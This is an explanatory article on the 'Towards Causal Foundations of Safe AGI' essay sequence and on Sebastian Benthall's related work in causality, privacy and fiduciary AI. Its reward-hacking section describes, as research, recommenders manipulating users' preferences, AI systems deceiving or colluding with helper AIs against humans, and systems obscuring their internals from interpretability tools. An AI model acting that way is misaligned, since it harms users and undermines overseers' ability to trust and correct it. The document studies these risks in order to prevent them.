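# Sebastian Benthall and the sequence "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI"

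## The five posts, their authors and the causal models they use

The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of five essays on how to reason precisely about what counts as an artificial agent, what an agent has reason to learn or control, and how its training can go wrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The group published the essays between 12 June and 21 July 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University School of Law, is a named author of four of them.

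In the opening post, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that many of the words people use when they worry about AI, such as influence, harm, manipulation and intent, are fundamentally about causes, so defining them properly requires a causal model. The group described the sequence as a summary of past work with pointers to open questions, and tried to limit jargon for readers from other fields.

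### Who signed what

The dates below come from the *Causality* index page on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site. The names follow the order of the bylines.

| Post | Date (2023) | Authors | Benthall's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 12 June | Everitt, Hammond, Ward, Carey, Fox, Benthall, MacDermott, Malik | sixth of eight |
| Causality | 20 June | Hammond, Everitt, Richens, Ward, Carey, Benthall, Fox | sixth of seven |
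| Agency | 30 June | MacDermott, Fox, Ward, Richens, Everitt | not an author |
| Incentives | 10 July | Everitt, Fox, Carey, MacDermott, Benthall, Richens | fifth of six |
| Reward Hacking | 21 July | Ward, Everitt, Benthall, Fox, MacDermott, Kazemi, Carey | third of seven |

Benthall's page on the forum lists only the same four posts by the Causal Incentives Working Group. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues neither name him as an author of the sequence's third post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, nor thank him in it. He appears higher in the by-line of the last post, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, than in any other.

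None of this shows who wrote what. Every post is signed "representing the Causal Incentives Working Group", with no note on contributions. Nothing on record confirms that the first name, which changes from post to post, is the lead drafter's, or that third of seven means a larger share of the work than sixth of eight, though both may be true. Carey (2024), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites the whole sequence as a single work by eight people and puts Benthall seventh, so the order of names was not fixed even inside the group.

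### Benthall and the working group

Benthall has a doctorate in information management and systems from the University of California, Berkeley. His dissertation, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall, 2018), used causal graphs five years before the sequence. He is now research director and a senior research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. According to the institute's *People* page, he applies techniques from computational economics and multi-agent systems to data protection and AI governance.

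The working group is older than Benthall's documented part in it. In 2019 Ryan Carey was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford. He remembers talking that year with Tom Everitt of DeepMind about whether causal models might help with problems in AI safety. FHI reported that the two founded the group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. By July 2023 it had spread to seven institutions and had thirteen members, according to *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, the slides for a conference tutorial (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). Five members were at Oxford and only two at Google DeepMind, so it would be a mistake to treat the sequence as a DeepMind publication. Benthall was the only member at an American university.

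The Causal Incentives Working Group's website lists its research papers up to 2024, and Benthall is not an author of any of them. The technical results that the posts summarise are therefore largely his colleagues' work. The list does not show what he added to how the posts present and apply those results.

### The posts that never appeared

The group promised on the landing page of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* to cover agency, incentives, misspecification, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility. Misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that fails to capture what its designers want, became the topic of the post on reward hacking. Generalisation (how a system behaves in situations unlike those it trained on), corrigibility (roughly, a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown) and fairness have no posts of their own, although *Incentives from a causal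 perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, touches on fairness.

A sixth post was planned. Ward and colleagues end the fifth, which they misnumber as the fourth, by announcing that the next would look at misgeneralisation. A reader later pointed out that it had not appeared and was told it had got "stuck on the backburner". In January 2026 the landing page still ended with Reward Hacking.

Material was available on the subjects missing from the posts. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues on 31 July 2023, ten days after the last post, had separate parts on fairness, human control (including shutdown) and generalisation.

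### Seeing and doing

The models come in the second post, and so does the man who illustrates them, a Mr Jones with a lawn and a sprinkler.

The definition of cause follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl and rests on intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. The sprinkler today influences the colour of the grass tomorrow because turning the sprinkler on would change the colour of the grass. Making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today, unless someone predicted it and acted on the prediction. Carey and colleagues add that A causes B *directly*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing A still changes B while all the others stay fixed. Directness therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. Adding soil moisture, for example, may replace the single arrow from sprinkler to grass with one arrow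 from sprinkler to soil moisture and another from soil moisture to grass.

A causal Bayesian network is a graph of such claims. Each variable is a node, arrows run from direct causes to effects and never form a loop, and every node has a rule that gives the probability of its values for each combination of values its direct causes can take. The simplest version of the lawn has two nodes, S for the sprinkler and G for the grass, and one arrow from S to G. The rules are:

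- P(S = on) = 0.3
- P(G = green | S = on) = 1
- P(G = green | S = off) = 0.3

Multiplying the probabilities in the rules gives the probability of each combination. The probability that the sprinkler is on and the grass is green is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The probability that the sprinkler is off and the grass is green is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The grass is therefore green with probability 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51.

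Suppose a neighbour sees green grass. The probability of green grass is 0.51, of which 0.30 comes from cases in which the sprinkler was on. Seeing the grass therefore nearly doubles the probability that the sprinkler was on, to P(S = on | G = green) = 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59.

Now suppose the neighbour makes the grass green, say by spray-painting it. This intervention, written do(G = green), replaces the rule for the grass with one that always yields green. The rule for the sprinkler doesn't change, so the green grass is no evidence about the sprinkler, and P(S = on | do(G = green)) = 0.3.

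The probabilities alone could not have given that answer, because the same table of combinations also fits a graph with the arrow reversed. In that graph, the grass is green with probability 0.51, and the sprinkler then comes on with probability 0.59 if the grass is green and never otherwise. Spraying the grass would raise the chance of a running sprinkler to 0.59, and turning on the sprinkler would leave the chance of green grass at 0.51. The two graphs give the same probabilities for everything the neighbour could see from the fence, but different predictions for what happens when somebody acts, which depend on the direction of the arrow.

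A causal network represents many probability distributions at once. With two variables of two values each, an experimenter can leave each variable alone or fix it at either value. That makes nine cases, including the one with no intervention, and the network gives the distribution for all nine.

The second post also claims, more boldly, that every statistical correlation ultimately comes from causal influence, so some causal network always fits the facts if the modeller adds enough variables, such as an unmeasured common cause. Many people who work with these models make this working assumption about the world, but the post offers no argument for it.

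### What would have happened otherwise

Interventions alone are not enough to analyse harm, intent and fairness, which depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, if Mr Jones's lawn is green and his sprinkler is running, one can ask whether the lawn would still be green had the sprinkler been off.

A causal Bayesian network cannot be used to answer the counterfactual question, because nothing in it links the hypothetical world to the actual one. A structural causal model provides that link by separating background (exogenous) variables, which both worlds share and which account for all the randomness, from the remaining (endogenous) variables, which follow deterministic rules and are open to intervention. A "twin graph" of the question shows two copies of the sprinkler and the grass, one actual and one hypothetical, with the same background variables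 feeding into both.

For this question the second post starts afresh with new assumptions. It rains with probability 0.3. The sprinkler is on exactly when it is dry. The grass is green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Update the background.** The sprinkler was on, and it never runs in the rain, so the probability of rain drops from 0.3 to 0.
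2. **Intervene.** Replace the sprinkler's rule with "off", and keep the weather as step 1 left it.
3. **Predict.** There is no rain and no sprinkler, so the grass is not green.

The counterfactual probability that the grass would have been green anyway is therefore 0. If the neighbour only observes that the sprinkler is off, it must be raining, so the grass is green with probability 1. If someone intervenes by switching the sprinkler off on an arbitrary day, the grass is green only if it rains, which has probability 0.3. Observation, intervention and counterfactual are the three rungs of what Carey presents as Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, and a model that can answer questions on one rung may be unable to answer those on the next.

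The two lawn examples use different figures. In the first, the sprinkler runs 30 per cent of the time and no other variable in the graph affects it. In the second, it runs 70 per cent of the time, the weather determines when, and the grass is always green if no one intervenes. The sprinkler happens to have the same effect in both examples: turning it on makes the grass green for certain, and turning it off leaves a 0.3 chance that the grass is green.

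One of the method's two limits is that its meaning of "otherwise" excludes backtracking counterfactuals. In everyday speech, someone might reason that if the sprinkler had been off, it would have been because of rain, so the grass would still have been green. In a structural causal model, the hypothetical world differs from the actual one only through the intervention and its effects, so turning the sprinkler off can't imply that it rained.

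The other limit is more serious in practice. The modeller has to know the deterministic rules, which often cannot be learned from data. Carey shows this with his own example of a lawn whose sprinkler runs half the time. In one model, 90 per cent of lawns need the sprinkler to be healthy and the other 10 per cent are healthy only without it. In a second model, 80 per cent need the sprinkler, 10 per cent are healthy regardless and 10 per cent are unhealthy regardless. (Carey prints 90, 5 and 5 per cent, which come close but do not quite match the first model.) The two models match under every possible intervention, so no experiment on sprinklers and grass could distinguish them. Yet the probability that a lawn that is in fact healthy would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 90 per cent in the first model and 100 per cent in the second. Carey acknowledges that critics of such questions object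 that the answers rest on assumptions nobody can test even in principle. He replies that the answer can often be bounded, which is some help, but the objection applies to any definition of harm or fairness that needs a counterfactual.

### Adding an agent

So far the sprinkler has followed a rule that nobody chose. The group uses causal influence diagrams to model Mr Jones as someone with a purpose. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, had based its analysis on these diagrams in 2021. They derive from influence diagrams, which decision analysts had used since the 1970s and 1980s. In the older diagrams only the effects of decisions need a causal reading, while in the causal version every arrow has one, so it makes sense to ask what happens if someone interferes with the weather report, not only with the tap.

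The diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes work as before, the agent sets the decision nodes, and utility nodes measure what the agent wants. In the lawn example, rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision and the greenness of the grass is a utility. An arrow into a decision node marks what the agent observes before choosing. Here an arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler because Mr Jones can look out of the window.

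The agent supplies the decision node's rule, called a policy, and chooses it to maximise expected total utility. In this example, green grass scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the chance of rain is still 30 per cent. Mr Jones has four simple policies. Watering always or only when it is dry gives an expected utility of 1, while watering never or only in the rain gives 0.3. The first two tie because water is free in this model, so it doesn't matter whether he waters on wet days. Once he chooses a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal Bayesian network again, and all the earlier calculations apply.

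An agent complicates the idea of an intervention. Suppose the neighbour plans to spray the lawn green. If Mr Jones hears of the plan before he settles his watering routine, he may choose a different routine. If he doesn't hear of it, he waters as before. The group calls the first case a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. MacDermott and colleagues represent the difference by giving each variable a second node, called a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that determines the variable. The agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism node but not to one on the ordinary node.

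The three kinds of question (observation, intervention and counterfactual) can be asked of models with no agent, one agent or many, which makes nine kinds of model. A model with more than one agent is a causal game, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. In one example, Mr Jones waters more often after he has sown new seed, and hungry birds, which cannot see the seed from afar, watch the sprinkler to decide whether to visit the lawn.

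## What the posts claim about agency, incentives, fairness and reward hacking

A causal influence diagram assumes we already know which variables are an agent's decisions. In the third post, which Benthall did not co-author, MacDermott and colleagues offer a way to check. They call a system goal-directed if it would change its policy when the consequences of its actions changed. For example, Mr Jones waters his grass to make it green, so he will probably water less if he gets a type that needs less water. An arrow from the grass's mechanism node to the sprinkler's represents this dependence, and an experimenter can test for it by changing the grass and seeing whether the watering policy changes. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which turned it into an algorithm for finding agents in data. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition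 and describes it as functional, meaning that it concerns how a system behaves and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

### Four kinds of incentive

In the fourth post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use four concepts to describe what an agent in a diagram would gain from information and from control. Two of them come from decision analysis, where value of information had been used since the 1960s and value of control since the 1980s. Everitt and colleagues added the other two, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, in their 2021 paper *Agent Incentives*, and proved a graphical test for each of the four. In the tests below, a directed path is one that follows the arrows.

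| Concept | Question about a variable X | What to look for in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | A path that carries information between X and the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes |
| Response incentive | Does the decision respond to X under every optimal policy? | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting the arrows from useless observations |
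| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X itself? | A directed path from X to the utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent raise its utility by influencing X? | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility |

In the fourth post, Mr Jones decides whether to water the grass knowing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The post gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. He now gains 3 if the grass is green and loses 1 if he waters. As before, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the grass is green if it rains or he waters.

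Without a forecast, Mr Jones does best by always watering, which gives him 3 − 1 = 2, compared with 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for never watering. With a perfect forecast he waters only on dry days and expects 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. The forecast is worth 0.3 because on three days in ten he can skip watering and avoid losing 1.

The graphical test needs no numbers. Information can travel against an arrow as well as along it; for example, wet ground is evidence of rain. Observing a variable in the middle of a path usually blocks the path, but if two arrows on the path point into that variable, observing it or one of its effects opens the path instead. The forecast is connected to the grass through the weather, which Mr Jones does not observe, so that path is open. Every path from the newspaper to the grass is blocked at either his decision or the forecast, both of which count as known, so observing the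 newspaper is useless and its arrow can be removed.

With these payoffs, his only optimal policy is to water when the forecast is dry. He therefore has a response incentive on the forecast, and on the weather as long as the forecast tracks it. The interventions here are post-policy, so he cannot adapt his policy to them. He cannot respond to the groundwater level or to tomorrow's grass, because no directed path leads from either to his decision. Some response incentives are desirable. For example, designers want an AI system to respond to an instruction to shut down.

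Mr Jones would also like to control the weather. If he could make it rain every day he would never water, and he would get 3 instead of 2.3. But his sprinkler does not affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive there. He has one on the grass. The formal definition imagines two copies of his decision, one that affects the world only through the grass and one that affects it in every other way, here by adding to his water bill. On a dry day he waters and gets 2. Now switch only the first copy to "don't water". The grass turns brown, he still pays for the water, and he ends up with −1. In symbols, the agent has the incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

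E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where X_d is the value that X would take under d, and U(X_d) is the utility when only X changes accordingly.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the graph alone could do better. A variable that fails the test cannot have the incentive under any choice of numbers, while one that passes has it under at least one choice. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a fail. For example, in the earlier version of the lawn, where water is free, the arrows are the same but the forecast is useless because Mr Jones can water every day. Everitt, Fox and colleagues admit that the graph gives only a yes or a no about whether an agent has an incentive to respond. Carey, whose thesis includes a journal-length extension of the 2021 paper, is more explicit that the graph can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one or give its strength,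 and that nobody has established how often an incentive the graph permits is actually present.

The fourth post also claims that most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model. Part of this claim is well supported. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that give identical probabilities under any policy, but only the fully causal one shows that a variable can have a response incentive. Value of information is an exception, since its test also works on diagrams that are not causal. The post leaves it to future work to establish which incentives strictly require a causal model, so "most" looks like a conjecture.

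The 2021 proofs cover an agent that makes one decision. Carey shows what changes with two, using a combination lock that opens at 9-9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has a reason to control the second. If it has set the first dial to 8, the second makes no difference. An incentive at one decision can thus depend on the policy at another. The single-decision tests still work for ruling incentives out if the modeller treats the other decisions as chance events. (Extending the analysis to several agents is harder.)

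### Fairness

A hiring decision should not respond to an applicant's gender, at least along some causal paths, so a response incentive on gender is a warning sign. Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is unfair if it would have been different had the person's gender or race been different. They prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

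Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the grade, and that gender does not. An optimal predictor can ignore gender, but using the school improves its predictions and makes them depend indirectly on race. They use the graph to propose withholding the school from the predictor as a remedy, which would presumably make it less accurate.

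The right approach is less clear when gender acts through something an employer may reasonably consider. Everitt, Fox and colleagues ask about a hiring system that gender influences only through the applicant's university degree, but they leave the question open. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, had already shown how such a system can be unfair. Suppose degrees in maths and statistics are equally valuable, and human reviewers give 5 points for either, but add a point for men and deduct one for women. Men make up 80 per cent of the mathematicians, and women 80 per cent of the statisticians. A model trained to imitate the reviewers from the degree alone will score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4.

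An auditor who had declared the degree a fair criterion would approve this model, even though it marks down statistics degrees only because more women study statistics. Checking the overall gap between men and women would not reveal the problem, because that gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.72.

In that example the reviewers were already biased. More surprisingly, training can reward unfair predictions even when the labels (the outcomes that the model learns to predict) are fair. Ashurst and colleagues imagine a music course on which men and women have equal aptitude and do equally well in the final exam. A model predicts the exam result from an earlier test. All men of high aptitude pass that test, but only 90 per cent of women of high aptitude do. The model can't distinguish a woman of high aptitude who failed the test from a student of low aptitude, so its predictions for women are on average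 0.04 lower than for men, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The graphical condition for this is that at least one of the model's inputs is both useful for the prediction and able to correlate with the sensitive attribute. Whenever this holds, some choice of numbers makes every optimal predictor widen the gap between groups. Most realistic prediction tasks probably meet the condition, but meeting it does not guarantee a wider gap. When Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met it, about 20 per cent widened the gap by more than 0.01. They trained these models to make all-or-nothing predictions, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. In another of their examples, two degrees have pass rates of 51 and 49 per cent, and the model predicts "pass" for everyone on one and "fail" for everyone on the other.

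Including each student's gender in the model's inputs removes the incentive, provided that training rewards accurate probabilities. The model can then correct for the biased test. Women who failed the test receive a prediction of 0.14 instead of 0.10, women who passed receive 0.903 instead of 0.905, and the average gap disappears. But the predictions now depend on gender directly as well as through the test, which counterfactual fairness forbids. The two standards conflict, and a causal diagram cannot determine which one an employer should follow.

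### The recommender and its user

The fifth post covers reward hacking, in which a system does well on its stated objective without doing the task its designers intended. Ward and colleagues focus on systems that learn from human feedback. People sometimes reward the wrong thing by accident, such as a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. More worryingly, the system could influence people to give it better feedback.

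Their main example is a content recommender whose objective is engagement. A user has to see a post before liking it, so the post can first change the user's mood or preferences, and those in turn affect whether the user clicks. The graph therefore contains the path

posts shown → user's preferences → clicks,

which is the test for an instrumental control incentive on the preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggest how such influence might pay off: it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. The path is there even if the system interacts with the user only once, although Ward and colleagues expect a stronger effect over longer interactions. They say it is unclear whether current recommenders really are manipulative.

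Several popular safety proposals do not remove this path. In scalable oversight, for example, a helper AI advises the human on what feedback to give, perhaps by pointing out an error in a plausible summary. This may well make deception harder, but the system's behaviour still affects its feedback through the human's preferences. It now also does so through the helper's advice, so the system has an incentive to deceive the helper too.

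The two AIs might even cooperate against the human. Ward and colleagues worry about agents that follow functional decision theory, which in their analysis means optimising a whole policy instead of a single action. Such a helper could recognise that its policy affects what the other system learns, and steer that system towards cooperation, even if both care only about the current step.

Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study the computations inside a neural network, would let the human give feedback on what a system is planning as well as on what it does. This again leaves the path through the human in place. The system may also have an incentive to fool the tools, if the network's internals count as a decision. If the human rewarded different behaviour, retraining would change the network's weights but not how behaviour follows from the internals. By the definition of agency,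 the decision therefore lies in the internals, and the system has an incentive to obscure them.

Designers could instead penalise the system for changing the user's preferences, using an impact measure that compares those preferences with what they would have been had the system done nothing or taken some safe baseline action. But the preferences then affect the system's score through the penalty as well as through the clicks, which gives the system an incentive to stop the user from developing new interests. Carey thinks designers sometimes want this. If political content creators are drawing users into extremism, a recommender that actively keeps preferences near a baseline could be useful.

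Helpers, interpretability or penalties could still reduce manipulation by making it rarer or less rewarding. A graph that shows only whether an incentive exists would look the same if they did.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a change to the objective itself. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political beliefs might qualify. Their method ignores whatever an action achieves by way of the delicate variable. To score an action a, it computes the utility of a while giving the delicate variable Z the value it would have had under a baseline action b:

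score(a) = U(a, Z_b).

In another invented example, a calm user clicks on a gentle post 50 per cent of the time and on an angry post 40 per cent of the time. Seeing an angry post makes the user angry, and angry users click on angry posts 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary recommender compares 50 with 80 and shows the angry post. With the gentle post as the baseline, the path-specific objective scores the angry post by the clicks it would get from a user who was still calm, which is 40 per cent, so the recommender shows the gentle post. Making the user angry no longer improves the score. The graph that describes this objective has no directed path from the decision to the user's preferences, so there is no longer an instrumental control incentive.

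Ward and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert, though a reader later objected to "covert". By this definition, a system that does not try to influence preferences is not manipulative. Unlike an impact measure, the path-specific objective also gives the system no reason to block new interests.

The path-specific recommender can still change people, though. Suppose calm users click on angry posts 60 per cent of the time instead of 40. The recommender then shows them the angry post because calm users like it, and they become angry. Ward and colleagues concede that path-specific objectives do not address echo chambers and filter bubbles, in which recommendations and preferences reinforce each other. They suggest combining the method with other techniques, but adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives. Carey defines a separate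 concept for such side effects, called the impact incentive. The graph permits one whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because most people can think critically, and the method's safety in that case depends heavily on this hypothesis. They say that proving a system is stable remains an open challenge.

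The objective is also hard to measure, because it depends on what a user's preferences would have been after posts that the user never saw. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot in general identify these quantities, except for effects over a single time step. Designers therefore need further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues used such assumptions to infer preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions, but so far only in a toy environment. *Agent Incentives* suggests a simpler approach, in which the recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. That model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues propose training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

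Even a correct calculation depends on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey considers a system that estimates the reward from each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the modeller counts only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears from the graph. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases. Carey hopes that Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying decisions can reduce this ambiguity, but the result still depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms.

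## Benthall's legal and social work, and how much of it appears in the posts

The tests in the posts apply once a modeller has decided who the agent is and what it wants. Much of Benthall's own research concerns the earlier questions of whom a system ought to serve and who may learn what about whom. He uses the same family of graphs but came to them independently. As a doctoral student, he worked with John Chuang, later his adviser, on what they called "Strategic Bayesian Networks". Another researcher, David Wolpert, then emailed him to say that Daphne Koller had done the same work ten years earlier. Benthall writes in his acknowledgements that Koller's multi-agent influence diagrams became a cornerstone of the dissertation.

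### What it means for information to flow

The dissertation starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, who had hired Benthall as a researcher and sat on his committee. In this theory, an information flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social context. A norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. For instance, a patient may describe an illness to a doctor in confidence, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. Benthall, Nissenbaum and Seda Gürses surveyed computer science papers that used the theory and found it difficult to apply to online platforms, because they carry data across many contexts at once and each norm belongs to a single context.

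Benthall therefore wanted a definition of information flow that did not presuppose a context. He adopted the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a message carries information about anything a suitably equipped observer could learn from it. This requires a regular, law-like connection, which Dretske calls "nomic", between the message and its subject. Pearl's causal graphs explain where such regularities come from.

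In his example, a teacher privately tells each student their rank in a test, with no ties. Eve hears that she came first, so she can infer that Bob was told he came second or lower. Did information about Bob flow to Eve? In the graph, arrows run from the test results to Bob's message and to Eve's. No arrow connects the two messages, but each is evidence about the other because they share a cause. Benthall answers by distinguishing the causal flow, which runs from the results to Eve, from the associations the flow has because of its place in the wider graph. He calls a causal flow with such associations a situated information flow.

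He measures the strength of an association by mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent:

I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If every ranking of n students is equally likely, the mutual information between the two messages is log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits. In a class of two, Eve's message settles Bob's rank, which is worth 1 bit. In a class of thirty it is worth about 0.05 bits.

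Some privacy rules restrict information by its origin and others by its topic, and the difference matters to engineers who have to build systems that comply with them. American health privacy law, for example, has a rule based on origin for psychotherapy notes, which are notes that a mental health professional made about a counselling session and kept apart from the rest of the medical record. Software can enforce such a rule if it tracks where each record came from. Rules based on topic, such as those covering anything "directly related to a student", are much harder to automate, because a harmless-looking record may reveal a great deal to someone with the right background knowledge. Benthall reproduces, in causal terms, a known result that the designer of a statistical database cannot in general rule out such disclosures.

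In 2019 he presented the definition at a symposium on the science of security. *Situated Information Flow Theory* argues that information does not flow like water or oil, because the meaning of data depends on how it was formed and what other data someone combines it with. Privacy researchers have made some use of the idea. For example, *Privacy* (2022) credits Benthall and his co-authors with expressing Dretske's associations in Pearl's causal language.

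### Data games

A data game measures what an information flow is worth to each of the people it affects. It is a multi-agent influence diagram with one optional arrow. In the "open" version the arrow is present and someone receives the information, while in the "closed" version it is absent. The strategic value of the arrow to agent a is

E[U_a | open] − E[U_a | closed],

with all players at equilibrium in each version, so that none of them could do better by changing strategy alone. Its tactical value is what the recipient gains by adjusting to the new information while everyone else carries on as before.

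With one agent making one decision, the tactical and strategic values both equal the value of information described in the group's posts. They can differ when other people can react. Suppose a financial adviser sells clients' secrets. The tactical value is positive, because the adviser collects the money and the clients' behaviour is taken as unchanged, so they keep confiding. If clients find out and stop confiding, the strategic value may well be negative. Benthall uses this to explain why confidentiality can benefit experts as well as their clients.

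His most striking example involves a shop and an employer. Half the population is well-off and half is poor. Well-off people will pay up to 10 for the shop's product and, because they are better educated, are worth 1 to the employer. Poor people will pay up to 1 and are worth −1. The shop knows what each customer will pay and charges just under that. Anyone the employer hires gains 1.

In the closed version, the employer can't distinguish good hires from bad ones. The average applicant is worth 0 to it, so it hires everyone and gains nothing. In the open version, the shop tells the employer what price it charged each applicant. The employer hires only those who were charged the high price and gains an average of 0.5 per applicant, so it would pay the shop at most that much for the data. The average applicant's gain falls from 1 to 0.5, and the poor, who had no part in the deal between the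 two firms, bear the whole loss. Benthall concludes that information flows are "not goods but rather strategic resources", and that trade in them tends to affect third parties.

Whether selling the prices harms the poor depends on how a tie is broken, though. When the average applicant is worth exactly 0, the employer is indifferent between hiring everyone and hiring no one, and in the model it hires everyone. If the average applicant were worth slightly less than 0, the employer would hire no one without the data. Selling the prices would then get the well-off half hired and leave the poor no worse off. Benthall does note that such a flow can correct a market inefficiency as well as harm people.

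He also admits that his models assume all the players know the true causal structure of their world, which he says is hardly ever the case.

### Six steps to a fiduciary AI

Confidentiality is one of the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee whom the law requires to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how to build or audit an AI system that upholds such duties on behalf of the company operating it. Benthall and David Shekman, who is at Northwestern University's law school, first posted the article on 27 July 2023, six days after the last post in the sequence.

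The usual alternative is consent, which they consider inadequate. Few users read the contracts they click through, and a system that learns to maximise clicks on advertisements may also learn to present its interface in a way that gets uninformed consent, even if nobody designed it to. Fiduciary duties cover what a contract leaves open. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Context.** Establish the social setting in which the system will act, including its purposes, roles and norms. Benthall and Shekman recommend contextual integrity for this.
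2. **Identification.** Decide who the principals are and whether some take priority. A medical AI might have patients as its principals, while the staff who operate it use a separate interface that simply obeys them.
3. **Assessment.** Work out the principals' best interests in that role, from their behaviour, stated preferences or measured well-being, or from a legal standard.
4. **Aggregation.** Combine the interests of different principals and settle what happens when they conflict.
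5. **Loyalty.** Align the system with those interests, and follow any narrower duties such as confidentiality.
6. **Care.** Meet the level of prudence appropriate to the context.

People's best interests are difficult to assess from their behaviour, because people often want a fiduciary when they cannot act in those interests themselves. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting a system keep learning its objective while it operates, since it could manipulate the people it learns from. Ward and colleagues raise the same concern in the fifth post.

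The law sometimes makes a step easier. Trustees in many American states, for example, must invest according to modern portfolio theory, so they don't have to work out each beneficiary's taste for risk. Combining the preferences of several principals is difficult because of a theorem about voting. Any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots either lets one voter dictate the result, allows only two outcomes, or rewards insincere votes. A legal duty of impartiality doesn't remove this problem, but it lets a fiduciary treat principals unequally so long as the unequal treatment doesn't come from self-interest or favouritism.

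Benthall and Shekman suggest that a duty of care could also set standards for a system's prior assumptions, which designers may leave to a software default. For example, a hiring system might have little data about people from a small minority. When it considers someone from that group, the data fit "hire" and "don't hire" almost equally well, so the prior assumptions largely determine the answer.

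### Loyalty and alignment

Benthall and Shekman argue that fiduciary AI is "sufficient, but not necessary" for AI alignment, because a fiduciary must be loyal to its principals and also stay within a role. For instance, a duty to collect only the data it needs limits its power to act beyond its intended design. Alignment alone imposes no such limits, so fiduciary AI is the stricter requirement.

If alignment means serving the principals' best interests, sufficiency follows almost by definition. But elsewhere in the article they describe the alignment problem as getting an AI to act on its users' *intentions*, which can differ from the users' interests, and when they do differ, they favour interests. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by mistake, which may be loyal but is not quite what the user asked for.

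A designer could also satisfy a court and still build a harmful system. The duty of loyalty requires the designer to use an assessment of the principals' interests in good faith, but that assessment may be wrong. Benthall and Shekman cite a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily harmful behaviour. They expect the duty of care to cover more of these errors as standards develop. That is plausible, but it means that whether the legal duties are sufficient depends on future law.

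They concede one possible exception in a footnote. An AI serving as a corporate director would owe shareholders a narrow duty, to protect the value of their investment, but might need general intelligence and wide powers to carry it out. They call this form of AI particularly risky. The exception is serious because the argument for sufficiency relied on narrow duties limiting the system's power.

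Critics of fiduciary duties for online platforms, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, object that a platform's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must obey the law whatever their shareholders want, and that breaking it costs shareholders money through fines, lost revenue and a damaged reputation. A statutory duty to users would be one more legal constraint, so a Delaware company that handled personal data as an intermediary in the European Union would have to put its duties to the people whose data it handled ahead of its duties to shareholders.

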